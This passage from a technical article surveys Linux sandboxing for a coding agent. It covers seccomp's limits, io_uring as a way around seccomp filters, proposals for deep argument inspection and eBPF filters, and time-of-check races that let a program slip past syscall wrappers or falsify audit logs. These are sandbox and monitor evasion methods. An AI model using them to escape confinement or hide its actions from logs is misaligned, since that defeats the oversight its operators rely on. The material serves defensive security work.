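A filter also cannot determine what a descriptor refers to, because it keeps no record of earlier calls. The registers for `write` hold a descriptor number, the address of a buffer and the number of bytes. Descriptor 3 may be a file in the project, a file elsewhere or a network connection, depending on which calls the process made earlier. Even if a filter allows writing only to descriptor 1, normally the program's standard output, the program can use `dup2` to make descriptor 1 refer to any other file it has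 open.

A rule about descriptor numbers is meaningful if the process can no longer change what they refer to. Strict mode meets this condition because the process cannot open, duplicate or receive new descriptors.

### Entering a stricter phase

A seccomp filter keeps no record of earlier calls, but a process can partly make up for this by installing another filter midway through its work. For example, a tool that signs software packages can read its private key, close any network connections, and install a filter that refuses to create sockets before it opens the package, which may be malicious. From then on, the process cannot open a network connection of its own. The new filter keeps no record of calls either, but the kernel stores the change by adding the filter to its list of installed filters.

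This requires the program's cooperation, because Ana's launcher cannot add a filter to an agent that is already running. An attacker has no reason to make hostile code restrict itself. The first filter also has to allow `seccomp` or `prctl`, the calls that install further filters. This conflicts with Trail of Bits' advice to stop a target from installing its own filters.

The new filter does not apply to processes that the program started earlier. If one of them still has network access, the restricted process could pass it the secret through a pipe or a file. And because filters can never be removed, the process cannot return to the earlier phase. That suits servers, which typically load their configuration once and then handle requests until they stop. Rossi and colleagues list several research systems that generate one filter for a server's start-up and a tighter one for serving requests.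 A coding agent, by contrast, moves back and forth between reading files and using the network, often within a single task.

Ana can still use phases if her launcher runs them in separate processes. The first process has network access and downloads the packages. When it finishes, the launcher starts a second process, with a filter that refuses internet sockets, to run the packages' build scripts. Every script inherits the filter, so the restriction does not depend on how the scripts are written.

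### io_uring

When a program uses io_uring, a seccomp filter cannot see even which operations the program requests. The program first calls `io_uring_setup` to create two queues, one for submissions and one for results, in memory that it shares with the kernel. To open a file, it writes an entry in the submission queue with a code for "open", the address of the path and the flags. It can add more entries, such as to create a socket or send a message, and then call `io_uring_enter` to have the kernel process them.

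The kernel runs the seccomp filter when a program calls `io_uring_enter`, but the registers hold just the descriptor of the queues, the number of new entries and a few settings. The operations are in memory shared between the program and the kernel. The kernel carries them out without the system-call entry at which seccomp would check each one. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the queue, so the program can submit operations without making any system call. If a filter refuses `openat` but allows io_uring, the program can still open files.

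Kernel developers noticed the gap early. In Edge's account, Jann Horn pointed out in 2020 that io_uring kept gaining operations, and Kees Cook, a maintainer of seccomp, replied that he had thought it was only for input and output. In another discussion that year, archived by Openwall (2020), a developer asked whether a filter that blocks `openat` should automatically block the same operation in io_uring. Linux does not do this. A filter written for `openat` may depend on registers that a queued operation does not have. A reader commenting below Edge's article also raised the question of what should happen if the filter refuses one operation in a batch and allows the others.

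The only safe course was to block io_uring as a whole, and many sandboxes did so. Google was also responding to kernel exploits that used io_uring. It reported on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2023) that 60% of the past year's submissions to its reward programme for kernel exploits had used io_uring, and that it had paid about $1 million for them. Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it. Rizzo, in *io_uring: add a sysctl to disable io_uring system-wide*, added a kernel setting that lets an administrator stop most unprivileged processes, or all processes, from creating new queues.

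Docker's default profile in 2026 blocks all three io_uring calls, and Docker's documentation gives container break-outs as the reason. containerd's list of allowed calls omits them. The package manager Lix's build sandbox returns `ENOSYS` for them. According to alois31's *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox*, Lix could not select which operations to allow, and the kernel kept adding new ones. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the change *block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy* added the three calls to the deny list of a filter meant to cut off network access.

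In January 2026, Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, proposed finer, per-process restrictions in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, because tools such as Docker could do little with seccomp except disable io_uring entirely. A month later, in *io_uring cBPF filter support*, Axboe (2026) submitted a version with classic BPF filters, which Leemhuis reports was merged for Linux 7.0.

Each of the new filters applies to one kind of operation and can permit or deny it. A denied operation fails with `EACCES` ("permission denied"), and the filter cannot refer it to a monitor. According to the liburing manual's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a sandbox can also deny every operation that has no filter, creating an allow list. Child processes inherit the filters and can only add to them. The filters do not affect queues that a process created earlier, so a launcher has to install them before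 it starts the agent. The launcher still needs a seccomp filter for ordinary system calls.

The kernel runs an io_uring filter after copying the operation's data out of the program's memory. For a queued `openat2`, the filter receives the flags and path options from the structure, which a seccomp filter cannot read when a program calls `openat2` directly. For a new socket, it receives the address family, type and protocol. But it does not receive the path of a file being opened. If the script queues requests to open the README and Ana's SSH key with the same flags, the filter again has to allow both or refuse both.

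## Proposals to let filters read memory or keep state

The io_uring filters arrived after ten years of proposals to give seccomp a similar feature. Kernel developers call this feature deep argument inspection, in which a filter would receive the data a pointer points to as well as the address. Other proposals would let a filter remember earlier calls. Linux has adopted neither for seccomp, mainly because developers did not find a design that was both free of races and simple enough to trust.

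### Path checks through seccomp

In March 2016, the developer Mickaël Salaün posted 17 experimental patches called seccomp-object. They let a process set rules about files and had seccomp check a call's path argument against those rules. The kernel looked up the path once for seccomp and again when it ran the call. To guard against a race, an LSM hook, a check point that the kernel reaches after it has found the file, compared the two results.

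In a 2016 review, Cook called the patches too complex for what they achieved. The first lookup repeated work the kernel would do anyway, and if an LSM hook had to make the final comparison, it might as well make the whole check. Cook also found that because the patches kept a reference to each path in a rule, a user could write rules to find out whether a file existed, even without permission to look.

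Cook saw two ways forward. One was to rewrite the start of every system call so that the kernel copied the arguments once, ran the filter on the copy and passed that copy to the call. He could not imagine doing this without slowing down ordinary calls. The other was to leave seccomp alone and write a policy language for the LSM hooks, like those of the existing security modules AppArmor and TOMOYO. An attacker could then reach the kernel's argument-processing code before any check, but Cook accepted this because a check at entry would need very similar code. He rejected the series except for one bug fix. Salaün's work later led to Landlock, which uses LSM hooks.

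### The 2019 discussion

The arrival of `clone3`, which reads its flags from memory, revived the subject. Its author, Christian Brauner, also worked on container software that passed some system calls to a privileged monitor. In a 2019 proposal for a conference session, he explained that a filter could pick out the right `mknod` calls because the device number is in a register, but could not do the same for `setxattr`, which receives the name of a file attribute through a pointer. He argued that seccomp should not hold back the design of extensible calls and should gain the ability to filter pointer arguments.

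Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, suggested in reply that individual system calls could opt in. For those calls, the kernel would copy the structure into its own memory, run a filter on the copy and carry out the call from it. He first thought the ordinary seccomp check might wait until the copy was ready, but dropped that idea a month later because reading the program's memory can fail and the `TRAP` and `TRACE` actions would cause trouble at that stage. He proposed a separate second filter instead.

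Cook liked the opt-in but still leaned towards LSM hooks. If a filter's author forbids opening `/etc/foo` with `open` but forgets `openat`, a program can still use `openat` to open the file, whereas an LSM hook can protect the file whichever call a program uses. However, he worried that the hooks are so deep in the kernel that only kernel developers would understand them well enough to write rules.

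At the Linux Plumbers Conference that September, Cook and Brauner (2019), in *Deep Argument Inspection*, went through the options and found a problem with each:

| Option | Objection |
|---|---|
| Read memory where seccomp runs now | Other threads can change the memory until the call copies it |
| Use LSM hooks | They can only accept or reject, do not know which system call led to them, and at the time were not available to unprivileged processes |
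| Add a seccomp hook inside every system call | The same code would have to go into every call, with many chances for mistakes |
| Save a copy of the memory for the filter | Seccomp would duplicate each call's parsing, and a file could be renamed after the check |
| Process all arguments before the call starts | Some calls follow lists of structures, the extra work might be slow, and its timing might reveal whether a file exists |

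The session ended without a definite conclusion, according to Edge (2019), in *Deep argument inspection for seccomp*.

### One copy for the filter and the call

In 2020, Cook narrowed the goal to system calls that take extensible structures, such as `clone3` and `openat2`. Seccomp would copy the structure when the call entered the kernel and add the copy to the filter's input. According to Cook's June 2020 message, the filter and the system call would both use that copy.

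Sharing the copy is essential. Suppose a filter allows `clone3` unless the structure contains `CLONE_NEWUSER`, and the filter and the call each make their own copy:

1. The kernel copies the structure for the filter. The flags ask for an ordinary child process.
2. The filter allows the call.
3. A second thread adds `CLONE_NEWUSER` to the flags in the program's memory.
4. `clone3` copies the structure again and creates a child in a new user namespace.

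With a shared copy, the change in step 3 has no effect, because the kernel does not read the program's memory again. Aleksa Sarai, who designed `openat2`, wrote in a May 2020 message that without a shared copy there would be "a trivial TOCTOU" and the filtering would be almost useless.

The copying need not add much overhead. Edge pointed out in a reader discussion that system calls already copy such arguments before using them, so seccomp would only move the copying earlier. But developers would have to change each participating call to look for the saved copy, which is one reason Cook wanted to start with a few calls.

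### Structures that grow

The `openat2` structure has three eight-byte fields. Suppose Ana wrote her filter for those 24 bytes, and a later kernel adds a fourth field.

A structure shorter than the filter expects is easy to handle, because a missing field means the same as zero. Cook proposed filling the missing part with zeros, and Jann Horn suggested that any load beyond the end of the structure could return zero.

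A longer structure is harder to check. If the fourth field is zero, the call's meaning is unchanged, and the filter should handle it as before. If the field is not zero, the call may request something that the filter's author never considered. Refusing every long structure would be safe, but it would break programs merely recompiled with newer headers. Horn wanted an instruction to test whether everything after a given offset was zero. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, ruled this out, saying "cbpf is frozen", meaning that classic BPF will get no new instructions.

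The kernel also has no good place to record which size a filter expects. A launcher and the program it starts may have been built for different versions of the structure, as Edge reports from Cook's message.

In September 2024, Sarai's *seccomp and pointers* presented a more detailed version of Cook's plan. The filter would receive an "effective size", the smallest valid size that includes every non-zero value. A 32-byte structure whose last field is zero would then look like the 24-byte version, and an old filter could handle it. A separate marker would indicate to the filter whether the program had passed non-zero data beyond what the kernel supported. Sarai had not solved a problem with installing filters. The kernel checks at installation that every load in a filter lies within `seccomp_data`, whose size would vary from call to call under this plan.

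According to the abstract of Sarai's talk, he tried again because seccomp profiles could not usefully filter `openat2`, which made it hard for systemd and other programs to use the call and its path options.

### Pointers inside structures

The structure passed to `clone3` can contain pointers, for example to a list of process IDs. Copying the structure copies only the address of the list, so another thread can still change the list after the check.

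To copy everything, the kernel would have to know how each call uses its structure. NYKevin, a commenter on Edge's article, asked whether some fields might hold a valid address only if the program had set a certain flag. If so, a general routine that followed every pointer could read meaningless addresses and fail. Cook wrote in his August 2020 slides, *seccomp feature development*, that some calls take linked lists of structures, which have no fixed length limit.

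Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what Linux includes, did not want to make seccomp much more complicated for this. Cook asked whether filters could see just the top-level structure and treat any pointers inside it as plain numbers. Torvalds called this "the most common situation by far" and asked whether anyone really needed more. He was probably right about `clone3` and `openat2`, since the flags that a sandbox wants to check are all in the top-level structure.

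Cook's August slides adopted this limit. Seccomp would inspect one level, for one system call at a time, and only where someone had shown a need. Cook included a draft of a larger `seccomp_data` in the slides and asked for someone to write the patches.

With this, Ana's filter could have allowed `openat2` only for reading, or refused `CLONE_NEWUSER` without blocking `clone3` altogether. It still could not have distinguished her SSH key from the README, because `openat2` takes the path through a separate pointer, outside the structure.

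### Why a copied path would not be enough

Cook's slides put path names out of scope because "they are not stable handles". If the kernel copied the path string once and shared the copy between the filter and the call, a second thread could no longer replace `/work/project/out/report.txt` with another string. It could still replace the directory `out` with a symbolic link to `/home/ana/.ssh` after the filter had approved the string. The kernel would then use the approved string but open a file in the wrong directory. Watson calls this a semantic race.

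The check can fail even without a race if the link was there from the start. For a relative path, the filter would also need the starting directory. It could compare the first 14 bytes with `/work/project/`, but it would then have to search the rest for `..` in a language without loops.

Cook said in the 2019 discussion that developers asked most often for checks on paths and network addresses. A shared copy of the structure would be enough to check the address passed to `connect`, because the kernel does not have to look up a name that someone could redirect, as it does with a path. Cook's plan did not cover `connect`, but Sarai noted that the same design could work for calls with fixed-size structures.

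### Extended BPF

Other proposals would replace the filter language, classic BPF, with its successor, extended BPF (eBPF), which has 64-bit registers and limited loops. eBPF programs can store data in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that keep their contents between runs. They can also call helper functions, which are kernel functions that do things like get the time or read another part of memory. The kernel already translates seccomp filters into eBPF internally on most processors, but people who write filters cannot use these features.

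With a map, a filter could enforce rules that need only a record of earlier calls, such as a limit on new processes. To cut off the network only after the agent had read a secret, the filter would also need a safe way to find out which file the agent had opened.

Sargun Dhillon posted patches for eBPF filters in 2018, but according to slides from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, the patches did not support maps, so filters still could not keep state. Cook was already reluctant because eBPF was changing quickly and he wanted "absolutely zero surprises" in seccomp.

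*eBPF seccomp filters* (Zhu, 2021) was another attempt, with maps and with helpers for reading the program's memory. In response, Lutomirski generally favoured letting filters use the eBPF language, but he was unsure about letting them keep state and even less convinced about letting them read memory. Zhu warned users not to base a security policy on memory contents, because the helpers did not prevent races. The helpers were meant for uses such as logging the files a program opens, or quickly rejecting calls that a separate monitor would have refused anyway.

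The main obstacle was that seccomp has to work for ordinary users. Ana's launcher can install a classic filter without administrator rights. If it could install an eBPF filter the same way, any program on the machine could make the kernel run much more complicated code, which would enlarge the attack surface that seccomp is meant to reduce. The kernel's verifier checks eBPF programs before they run, but a bug in it or in a helper could give an attacker access to kernel memory.

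Cook's June 2021 reply to the patches said that there was "no story for unprivileged eBPF". He searched the kernel's history for eBPF fixes whose descriptions contained words such as "overflow", "leak" or "use after free":

| Year | Fixes found |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 |
| 2018 | 16 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2021, to 1 June | 6 |

A keyword search is a rough measure, since some of the bugs it found may have been harmless and it may have missed fixes described in different words. But Cook considered the rate far too high for something that sandboxes depend on. Blocking the `bpf` system call could protect a sandbox, but then a container launcher inside it could not install its own eBPF filters.

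Lutomirski added that seccomp's limits were part of its value. He said it was simple enough for people to understand the whole implementation, and it worked almost unchanged without privileges. Tianyin Xu, one of the researchers behind the patches, answered that they wanted to offer eBPF alongside classic filters and believed they could do so without reducing security.

### A research version with state and safe memory access

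In *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed the patches further. Their memory helpers can prevent the race that Zhu had warned about either by copying the data to memory that only the kernel can access or by stopping the program from writing to the original while the call is in progress. As in Cook's plan, copying is safe only if the system call also uses the copy.

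The paper's main results concern filters that keep state. A container launcher such as runc must install its filter before it gives up its privileges, and then call `execve` to start the container's program. A classic filter must therefore allow `execve` for as long as the container runs, whereas an eBPF filter can allow it once and then refuse it. This would not help Ana, because her agent constantly starts new programs.

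Another filter limits how often a program can make a particular `keyctl` call, because attackers had exploited a kernel bug by repeating the call until a counter overflowed. The published example compares its count with the limit and then increases the count in a separate step. This creates a small race, because two threads that make the call at the same moment could both pass the comparison before either increases the count. eBPF has atomic operations that could prevent this race.

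Jia and colleagues also built filters that change when a server finishes starting up and begins to handle requests. Unlike a classic filter, such a filter can allow new calls later, so it can allow fewer during start-up. The number fell by 33.6% to 55.4% across six servers, and from 109 to 52 for the web server NGINX. The server signals the change of phase by making a system call with the number −1, which any code in the process could also do.

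To measure the cost, the researchers timed `getppid`, a very short system call, under a policy that denied 245 other calls:

| Method | Processor cycles per call |
|---|---|
| No filter | 244 |
| Classic filter, skipped because the call is always allowed | 298 |
| Classic filter, optimised by libseccomp | 329 |
| eBPF filter | 332 |
| Classic filter, libseccomp's default | 493 |
| Separate monitor, through user notification | 15,045 |

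An eBPF filter is about as fast as a good classic filter and about 45 times faster than passing the call to a separate monitor. These figures were measured with `getppid`, which takes no arguments, so they do not include the time needed to copy or protect memory.

### SysComb

SysComb, which Rossi and colleagues published in August 2026, uses eBPF without changing seccomp or the rest of the kernel. A developer chooses points in a program where its needs change, such as the function in which NGINX begins its main loop. SysComb attaches small eBPF programs to those points. When a thread reaches one of the points, SysComb records the thread's new state in a map, and on each system call it looks up whether that state allows the call.

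In one mode, the rules can only become stricter, as with seccomp. In the other, a thread can regain permissions when it moves to a new state, but only if that transition is on an approved list. The list prevents an attacker from jumping to a more permissive state that the program could not normally reach directly from its current one.

SysComb blocks system calls by attaching to about 1,000 kernel functions that implement them. When it blocks a call, it always returns an error, even if it also kills the program, because the kernel might otherwise carry out part of the call before the program stops.

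SysComb checks only system-call numbers. Rossi and colleagues say that it could also check arguments in registers, but they exclude pointers because of races. SysComb therefore cannot distinguish opening the README from opening the SSH key. Its state also depends on which chosen points in the code a program has reached, and a hostile script can read a secret without passing any of them. For programs in Python or JavaScript, a developer would have to understand the internals of the language's runtime and attach SysComb to it. Loading SysComb requires administrator rights, although it gives them up before the program starts.

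In tests on nine servers, the more flexible mode allowed an average of 35% fewer system calls during start-up than a single filter for the whole run, and 22% fewer while the server was handling requests. For 17 of 45 kernel vulnerabilities, the filter for handling requests protected more of the servers than a single filter did.

A `getpid` call took 166 nanoseconds without any checks, 217 with seccomp, 303 with SysComb set only to log violations, and 487 with SysComb set to block calls. In tests of whole applications, the 90th-percentile response time was 0.7% higher with SysComb than with seccomp for the DNS server Bind, and about 13% higher for NGINX (8.4 milliseconds, up from 7.4).

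### What Linux has merged

By the summer of 2026, Linux had merged none of the proposals for seccomp, and filters still used classic BPF, received the same 64 bytes and kept no state. Rossi and colleagues note that the patches by Jia and colleagues did not get enough support from kernel developers. Cook's *seccomp updates for v6.18-rc1* (2025) fixed a race in user notification, and his *seccomp update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) changed only a test. In July 2026, a patch by Ruan renamed an internal seccomp function and simplified its return value.

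The shared copy exists only in io_uring. Axboe chose classic BPF for io_uring's filters because containers often restrict eBPF. According to the liburing manual, whoever installs a filter specifies how much data the filter expects for each operation, such as 24 bytes for `openat2`.

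## Races on arguments held in memory

A monitor that enforces Ana's file rules has to copy the path out of the program's memory. If it then lets the call proceed, the kernel copies the path again. The monitor's decision is reliable only if the two copies are the same.

### Two copies of one path

Garfinkel illustrates the problem with a Janus policy that lets a program read `/tmp/foo` and no other file. Two of the program's processes, A and B, share the memory that contains the path:

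| Step | Event | String in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A calls `open` and passes the string's address | `/tmp/foo` |
| 2 | Janus suspends process A and copies the string | `/tmp/foo` |
| 3 | Janus compares its copy with the policy and approves the call | `/tmp/foo` |
| 4 | Process B overwrites the string | `/etc/shadow` |
| 5 | The kernel copies the string | `/etc/shadow` |
| 6 | The kernel opens the file and returns a descriptor to process A | `/etc/shadow` |

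Janus applied the policy correctly to the string it read, but the string had changed by the time the kernel read it and opened the file it named. The attack works only if process B changes the string between Janus's copy in step 2 and the kernel's copy in step 5. If the change came earlier, Janus would read `/etc/shadow` and refuse the call, and if it came later, the kernel would open `/tmp/foo` from its own copy of the string.

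The kernel still checks ordinary file permissions in step 6. Normally only privileged programs can read `/etc/shadow`, which contains the users' password hashes, so this attack needs a program with that right. An attack on Ana's SSH key would not need special privileges, because her agent runs under her user ID.

### Check, audit and replacement

Watson traces the problem to an old assumption that system calls are atomic, meaning that nothing else can intervene between a call's start and end. He does so in a blog post about his experiments, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007).

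Watson calls a race syntactic if the argument's bytes change and semantic if only their meaning changes, so Garfinkel's example is a syntactic race. Wrappers can also have ordinary bugs in their own locking. Watson concentrated on syntactic races because they do not depend on the internals of a particular wrapper or kernel.

The effect of a race depends on what the wrapper does with the argument:

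| Watson's name | What the wrapper does | Effect of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-check-to-time-of-use | checks the argument | the kernel performs an operation that the policy forbids |
| Time-of-audit-to-time-of-use | records the argument | the log shows a different operation from the one the kernel performed |
| Time-of-replacement-to-time-of-use | replaces the argument with a safe one | the kernel uses a value that the program has put back |

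Watson knew of no earlier research on audit and replacement races.

An audit race can happen after the kernel has read the argument. In the lecture *Concurrency and security*, Watson (2014) gives the example of a wrapper that looks for intrusions. A process opens `/home/ko/.forward`, a file that controls where a user's mail goes. The wrapper reads the path only after the kernel has done so. By then, a second process has changed the string to `/home/ko/Inbox`, so the wrapper records that the process opened an ordinary mailbox.

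The lecture's example of replacement is Sysjail, which confines programs to a jail with its own network address. If a program asks to listen on `0.0.0.0`, which normally means all the machine's addresses, Sysjail replaces it with the jail's address in the program's memory. If a second process then restores `0.0.0.0` before the kernel reads the memory, the program listens on every address.

### One processor and several

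On a single processor, the second thread can act only while the first is waiting for something. For example, operating systems sometimes move blocks of memory, called pages, to disk. If the kernel needs a page that is on disk, the processor can run other threads until the page is loaded. According to Watson, loading it takes several million processor cycles, more than enough time to change an argument.

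Watson first thought that this exposed only calls with several pointer arguments, such as `rename`, where the kernel can pause between copying the two paths. He later realised that the kernel can also pause partway through copying a single string if it crosses a page boundary.

When a program opens a TCP connection, `connect` also normally waits for the other machine to answer. The kernel copies the address before this wait, but a wrapper that records the address at the end of the call reads it afterward.

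On a machine with several processors, the second thread can run at the same time as the wrapper and the kernel, so the attack does not depend on a wait. The windows are shorter, at 10,000 to 100,000 cycles instead of more than a million, because the race runs at the speed of memory rather than of a disk or network. Watson pointed out in his 2007 blog post that even notebook computers had several processors by then.

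### Watson's experiments

Watson attacked three systems on a machine with a 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon processor. The Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) ran small policy programs inside the kernel. Systrace, which came with OpenBSD and NetBSD, passed calls to a separate policy process, much as Janus did. CerbNG was an add-on for FreeBSD that applied rules to system calls. Watson tested two Systrace policies, Sysjail and the monitor mode in a prerelease version of Sudo. The monitor mode logged the commands that users ran with another user's rights.

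| System | Result | Length of the window in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GSWTK | bypassed access checks and falsified audit records | often 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Systrace with Sudo's monitor mode | put false command lines in the log | over 430,000 |
| Systrace with Sysjail | used a network address outside the jail | over 100,000 |
| CerbNG | bypassed checks and falsified the log of commands | not given |

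At 3.2 GHz, 5,000 cycles take about 1.6 microseconds and 430,000 take about 134. Systrace had longer windows because the machine had to switch to the policy process and back before the kernel could carry out the call.

Watson reports a 100% success rate across the packages but does not give the number of attempts. The longer windows did not make the attacks measurably easier, so making a monitor faster is unlikely to protect it. In his 2014 lecture, Watson warned developers that an attacker may be able to widen any narrow window in an unexpected way.

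Sudo's monitor mode followed a user's session by logging each `execve` call. By replacing the command lines, Watson could falsify the log and hide everything the attacker did afterwards. The Sysjail attack was also serious, because Sysjail was meant to contain processes with administrator rights and an escape gave an attacker more power than usual.

Watson had told all the affected vendors about the vulnerabilities at least six months before he published them, and some of them years before.

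### Wrappers without the race

GSWTK came with 23 wrappers for Unix or for all platforms. Watson tried his attacks on some of them and inspected the code of the others, and he found at least one vulnerability in 16 of the 23. These are some of the wrappers he describes, including some built for intrusion detection:

| Wrapper | Purpose | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| `callcount` | counts system calls | none; uses only the call number |
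| `seq-kernel` | looks for suspicious sequences of calls | none; uses only the call number |
| `noadmin` | denies all privileged operations | none; uses the process's credentials |
| `dbexec` | allows programs to run if their paths are in a database | a program can substitute a different path during the check |
| `conwatch` | tracks network connections | a program can hide the address and port it used |
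| `dbsynthetic` | redirects a program to substitute files | a program can undo the redirection and discover the real paths |
| `dbfencrypt` | encrypts files whose names contain a dollar sign | a program can write unencrypted data and get around a ban on renaming |

The wrappers without a vulnerability used only information that the program could not overwrite. The call number reaches the kernel in a register, and the kernel stores a process's credentials, such as its user ID, in kernel memory. A seccomp filter, like `callcount`, is safe because it uses only information that the program cannot overwrite.

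For the same reason, none of these three wrappers could single out the call that opens Ana's SSH key.

### Attempts to repair wrappers

Developers tried several ways of keeping wrappers while removing the race, and Watson examined the main ones.

One approach was to freeze the arguments during the call. Pawel Dawidek, one of CerbNG's developers, experimented with making the pages that contained them read-only. But a page usually contains other data, and a harmless thread that tries to write to that data gets an unexpected fault.

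Freezing a page completely is also difficult. The same physical memory can appear at several addresses, and the kernel has to protect all of them. If the page is part of a file mapped into memory, the kernel also has to block ordinary writes to that file. And it has to stop the program from replacing the protected page with a writable one. Watson found that CerbNG protected some pages incorrectly and left arguments exposed while it was copying them.

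Another approach was to move the arguments to a reserved area of the process's memory. Systrace had such an area, called the stack gap, so that a wrapper could replace an argument with a longer one. Niels Provos, who created Systrace, suggested that the stack gap might also prevent races, because each process had its own. However, the threads of a process share it. Watson found that on OpenBSD, even a program without threads could replace the stack gap with memory that another process could write to.

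Early versions of Janus created a read-only area inside the program's memory and copied arguments there before checking them. Like Tor's sandbox, Janus had to guard every call that could change the area, such as `mmap`, `mprotect` and `mremap`. Garfinkel writes that the developers abandoned this method because of its overhead and because they were not sure they had restricted access well enough.

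Garfinkel also considered leaving the argument in place and checking that no other process or thread could change it. Checking that Linux lists the memory as private is not enough, because changes to a privately mapped file may still show up in a page of the mapping until the process writes to that page. The monitor would therefore have to read the argument and write it back to make sure the process had its own copy. The method rules out multithreaded programs, so it would not suit a coding agent.

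SLIC, a research system by Douglas Ghormley and colleagues, saved a copy in kernel memory when a wrapper or the kernel read part of the program's memory. It kept the copy for that thread and used it for later reads. SLIC had to replace the kernel's copying routines, because the saved copy is useless if the kernel rereads the original. According to Watson, copying and storing every pointer argument slowed the system significantly. None of the protected systems he examined correctly handled calls that both read and write the same memory.

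More recent systems make repeated reads agree with less overhead. *Midas* (Bhattacharyya, Tesic and Payer, 2022) takes snapshots of the program's memory when needed, so that every read of an object during one system call returns the same value. Its developers measured an average overhead of 3.4% over a range of workloads, and between 0.2% and 14% on workloads that make many system calls. *SafeFetch* (Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida, 2024) stores the data that the kernel fetches. Its reported overhead averages 4.4% on LMBench, a benchmark of basic operating-system functions.

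Both systems address bugs in which the kernel itself reads the same memory twice. They could protect a wrapper's check only if the wrapper read the arguments through the same snapshot or store as the kernel. A monitor that fetched the path separately might check a different path from the one the kernel uses.

Lee Badger, one of GSWTK's developers, suggested checking after the call and repairing the damage if the program had broken a rule. Some damage is hard to repair, because by then `unlink` may have deleted a file and `connect` has contacted another machine. The later check is also open to the same kind of race as auditing, because the program may have restored the approved argument before the check runs.

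Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, reject late checks for a similar reason. Their tool, Chronos, tests whether a new version of a program has fixed a race. If the new version still performs the forbidden operation before detecting the change and stopping, Chronos labels it vulnerable, because "a later check cannot undo a use the contract forbids". Chronos mainly tests races on file paths, and its threat model excludes changes to a call's arguments in memory.

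Even a repair that freezes or copies the string correctly leaves semantic races open.

Watson also discusses a larger change: having a program send the kernel a single message containing the call and all its data, so that the wrapper and the kernel could use the same message. The code at the kernel's entry point would have to know the layout of every call's arguments, but in existing kernels this knowledge is spread over many layers. In Light Blue Touchpaper, he concluded that wrappers "are a bad idea" for anyone unwilling to rewrite the operating system in this way, and recommended security checks built into the kernel.

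### Janus's buffer in kernel memory

The later version of Janus avoided the argument race without rewriting the operating system. Its kernel module arranged for the policy program and the kernel to read the same protected copy:

1. When the module catches a system call, it looks in a table to find out which arguments point to the program's memory.
2. It copies the data into a buffer in kernel memory reserved for the calling thread.
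3. It changes the pointers in the thread's saved registers so that they lead to the buffer.
4. It sets a flag that permits the kernel to take this call's arguments from kernel memory.
5. The policy program reads the arguments from the buffer and makes its decision.
6. If the policy program allows the call, the kernel reads the arguments from the same buffer.

In Garfinkel's example, process B could still write `/etc/shadow` over the original string, but neither Janus nor the kernel would read that string again. The buffer works the same way if the second writer is a thread. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, partly because threads can also share a working directory and file descriptors, which the buffer does not protect.

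Copying arguments required extra code in the kernel. This code made up about a quarter of the module, which had well under 2,000 lines in total. Most of the arguments that mattered were paths or socket addresses, so the developers could usually add support for another call by filling in one table entry.

The flag in step 4 introduced a new danger. The kernel normally rejects program arguments that point to its own memory. If the module set the flag but failed to change one of the pointers, perhaps because it was inside a structure, a hostile program might be able to use that pointer to reach kernel memory. The developers considered giving the policy program more control over the buffer, which would have simplified the module. They decided against it because unprivileged programs were meant to have access to the module, and a mistake there could give them a way into the kernel.

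Cook's 2020 plan for seccomp relied on the same principle. Seccomp's user notification has no shared copy, so if a monitor lets the original call continue, the kernel rereads the arguments from the program's memory.

### Audit races in current tools

Ana might also run a tool that records what her agent does, to check afterwards whether it has read her key. Many such tools attach eBPF programs to system calls. With an audit race, the log might show that the agent opened the README when it had opened the key, but the race would not give the agent access to any more files.

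Houssel and colleagues found in 2026 that this problem affects all the eBPF program types they studied except those that use LSM hooks, if the programs are attached to system calls with pointer arguments. It does not matter much whether the tool reads the argument at the start of the call or at the end, because each choice leaves a window:

| When the tool reads the path | How the record can become wrong |
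|---|---|
| At the start, before the kernel's copy | the program changes the path before the kernel reads it |
| At the end, after the kernel's copy | the program changes the path after the kernel has read it |

*Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, Fournier's January 2026 account of Datadog's monitoring product, explains why a developer might read a path at the end of a system call instead of the start. eBPF programs cannot wait for the kernel to load a page from disk, so reading the path at the start fails silently if its page is not in memory. By the end of the call, the kernel has loaded the page to read the path itself. But the monitored program can change the string before then.

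Aqua Security's documentation for Tracee, *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions*, acknowledges the race. In its example, a program calls `execve` with the path `/bin/ls`. Tracee records the path, the program changes it to `/bin/bash`, and the kernel starts `bash` while Tracee reports `ls`. Aqua Security advises users to compare the `execve` record with an event from `security_bprm_check`, an LSM hook at which the kernel checks the program it is about to run. If the two records name different programs, someone may have changed the argument.

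Falco used to produce one event at the start of each system call and another at the end. Since version 0.42, released in 2025, it has sent only the later event for processing. According to Falco's release notes, this reduced its processor use by up to 30%. To limit races, it still captures some data internally at the start of a few calls.

The plan for this change, *Disable support for syscall enter events* (2024), lists five protected calls: `connect`, `open`, `creat`, `openat` and `openat2`. For `connect`, Falco would take the address from the kernel's data, which the program cannot overwrite. For the four calls that open files, it would save the path at the start of the call. Saving the path prevents a program from hiding it by changing it later, but not from changing it in the short time before the kernel makes its copy.

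Houssel and colleagues counted 30 calls with pointer arguments in Falco's attack signatures, including the five protected calls. The signatures also include calls that rename and delete files, which the plan does not list. The plan gives hooks deeper in the kernel as a long-term solution, but when it was written, Falco's drivers could attach only to tracepoints, the kernel's fixed points for tracing.

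Datadog's product avoids the race by working out paths from the kernel's own record of files and directories. Fournier says that in the rare cases where the product needs the text the program supplied, it waits for the kernel to copy the text and reads only that copy.

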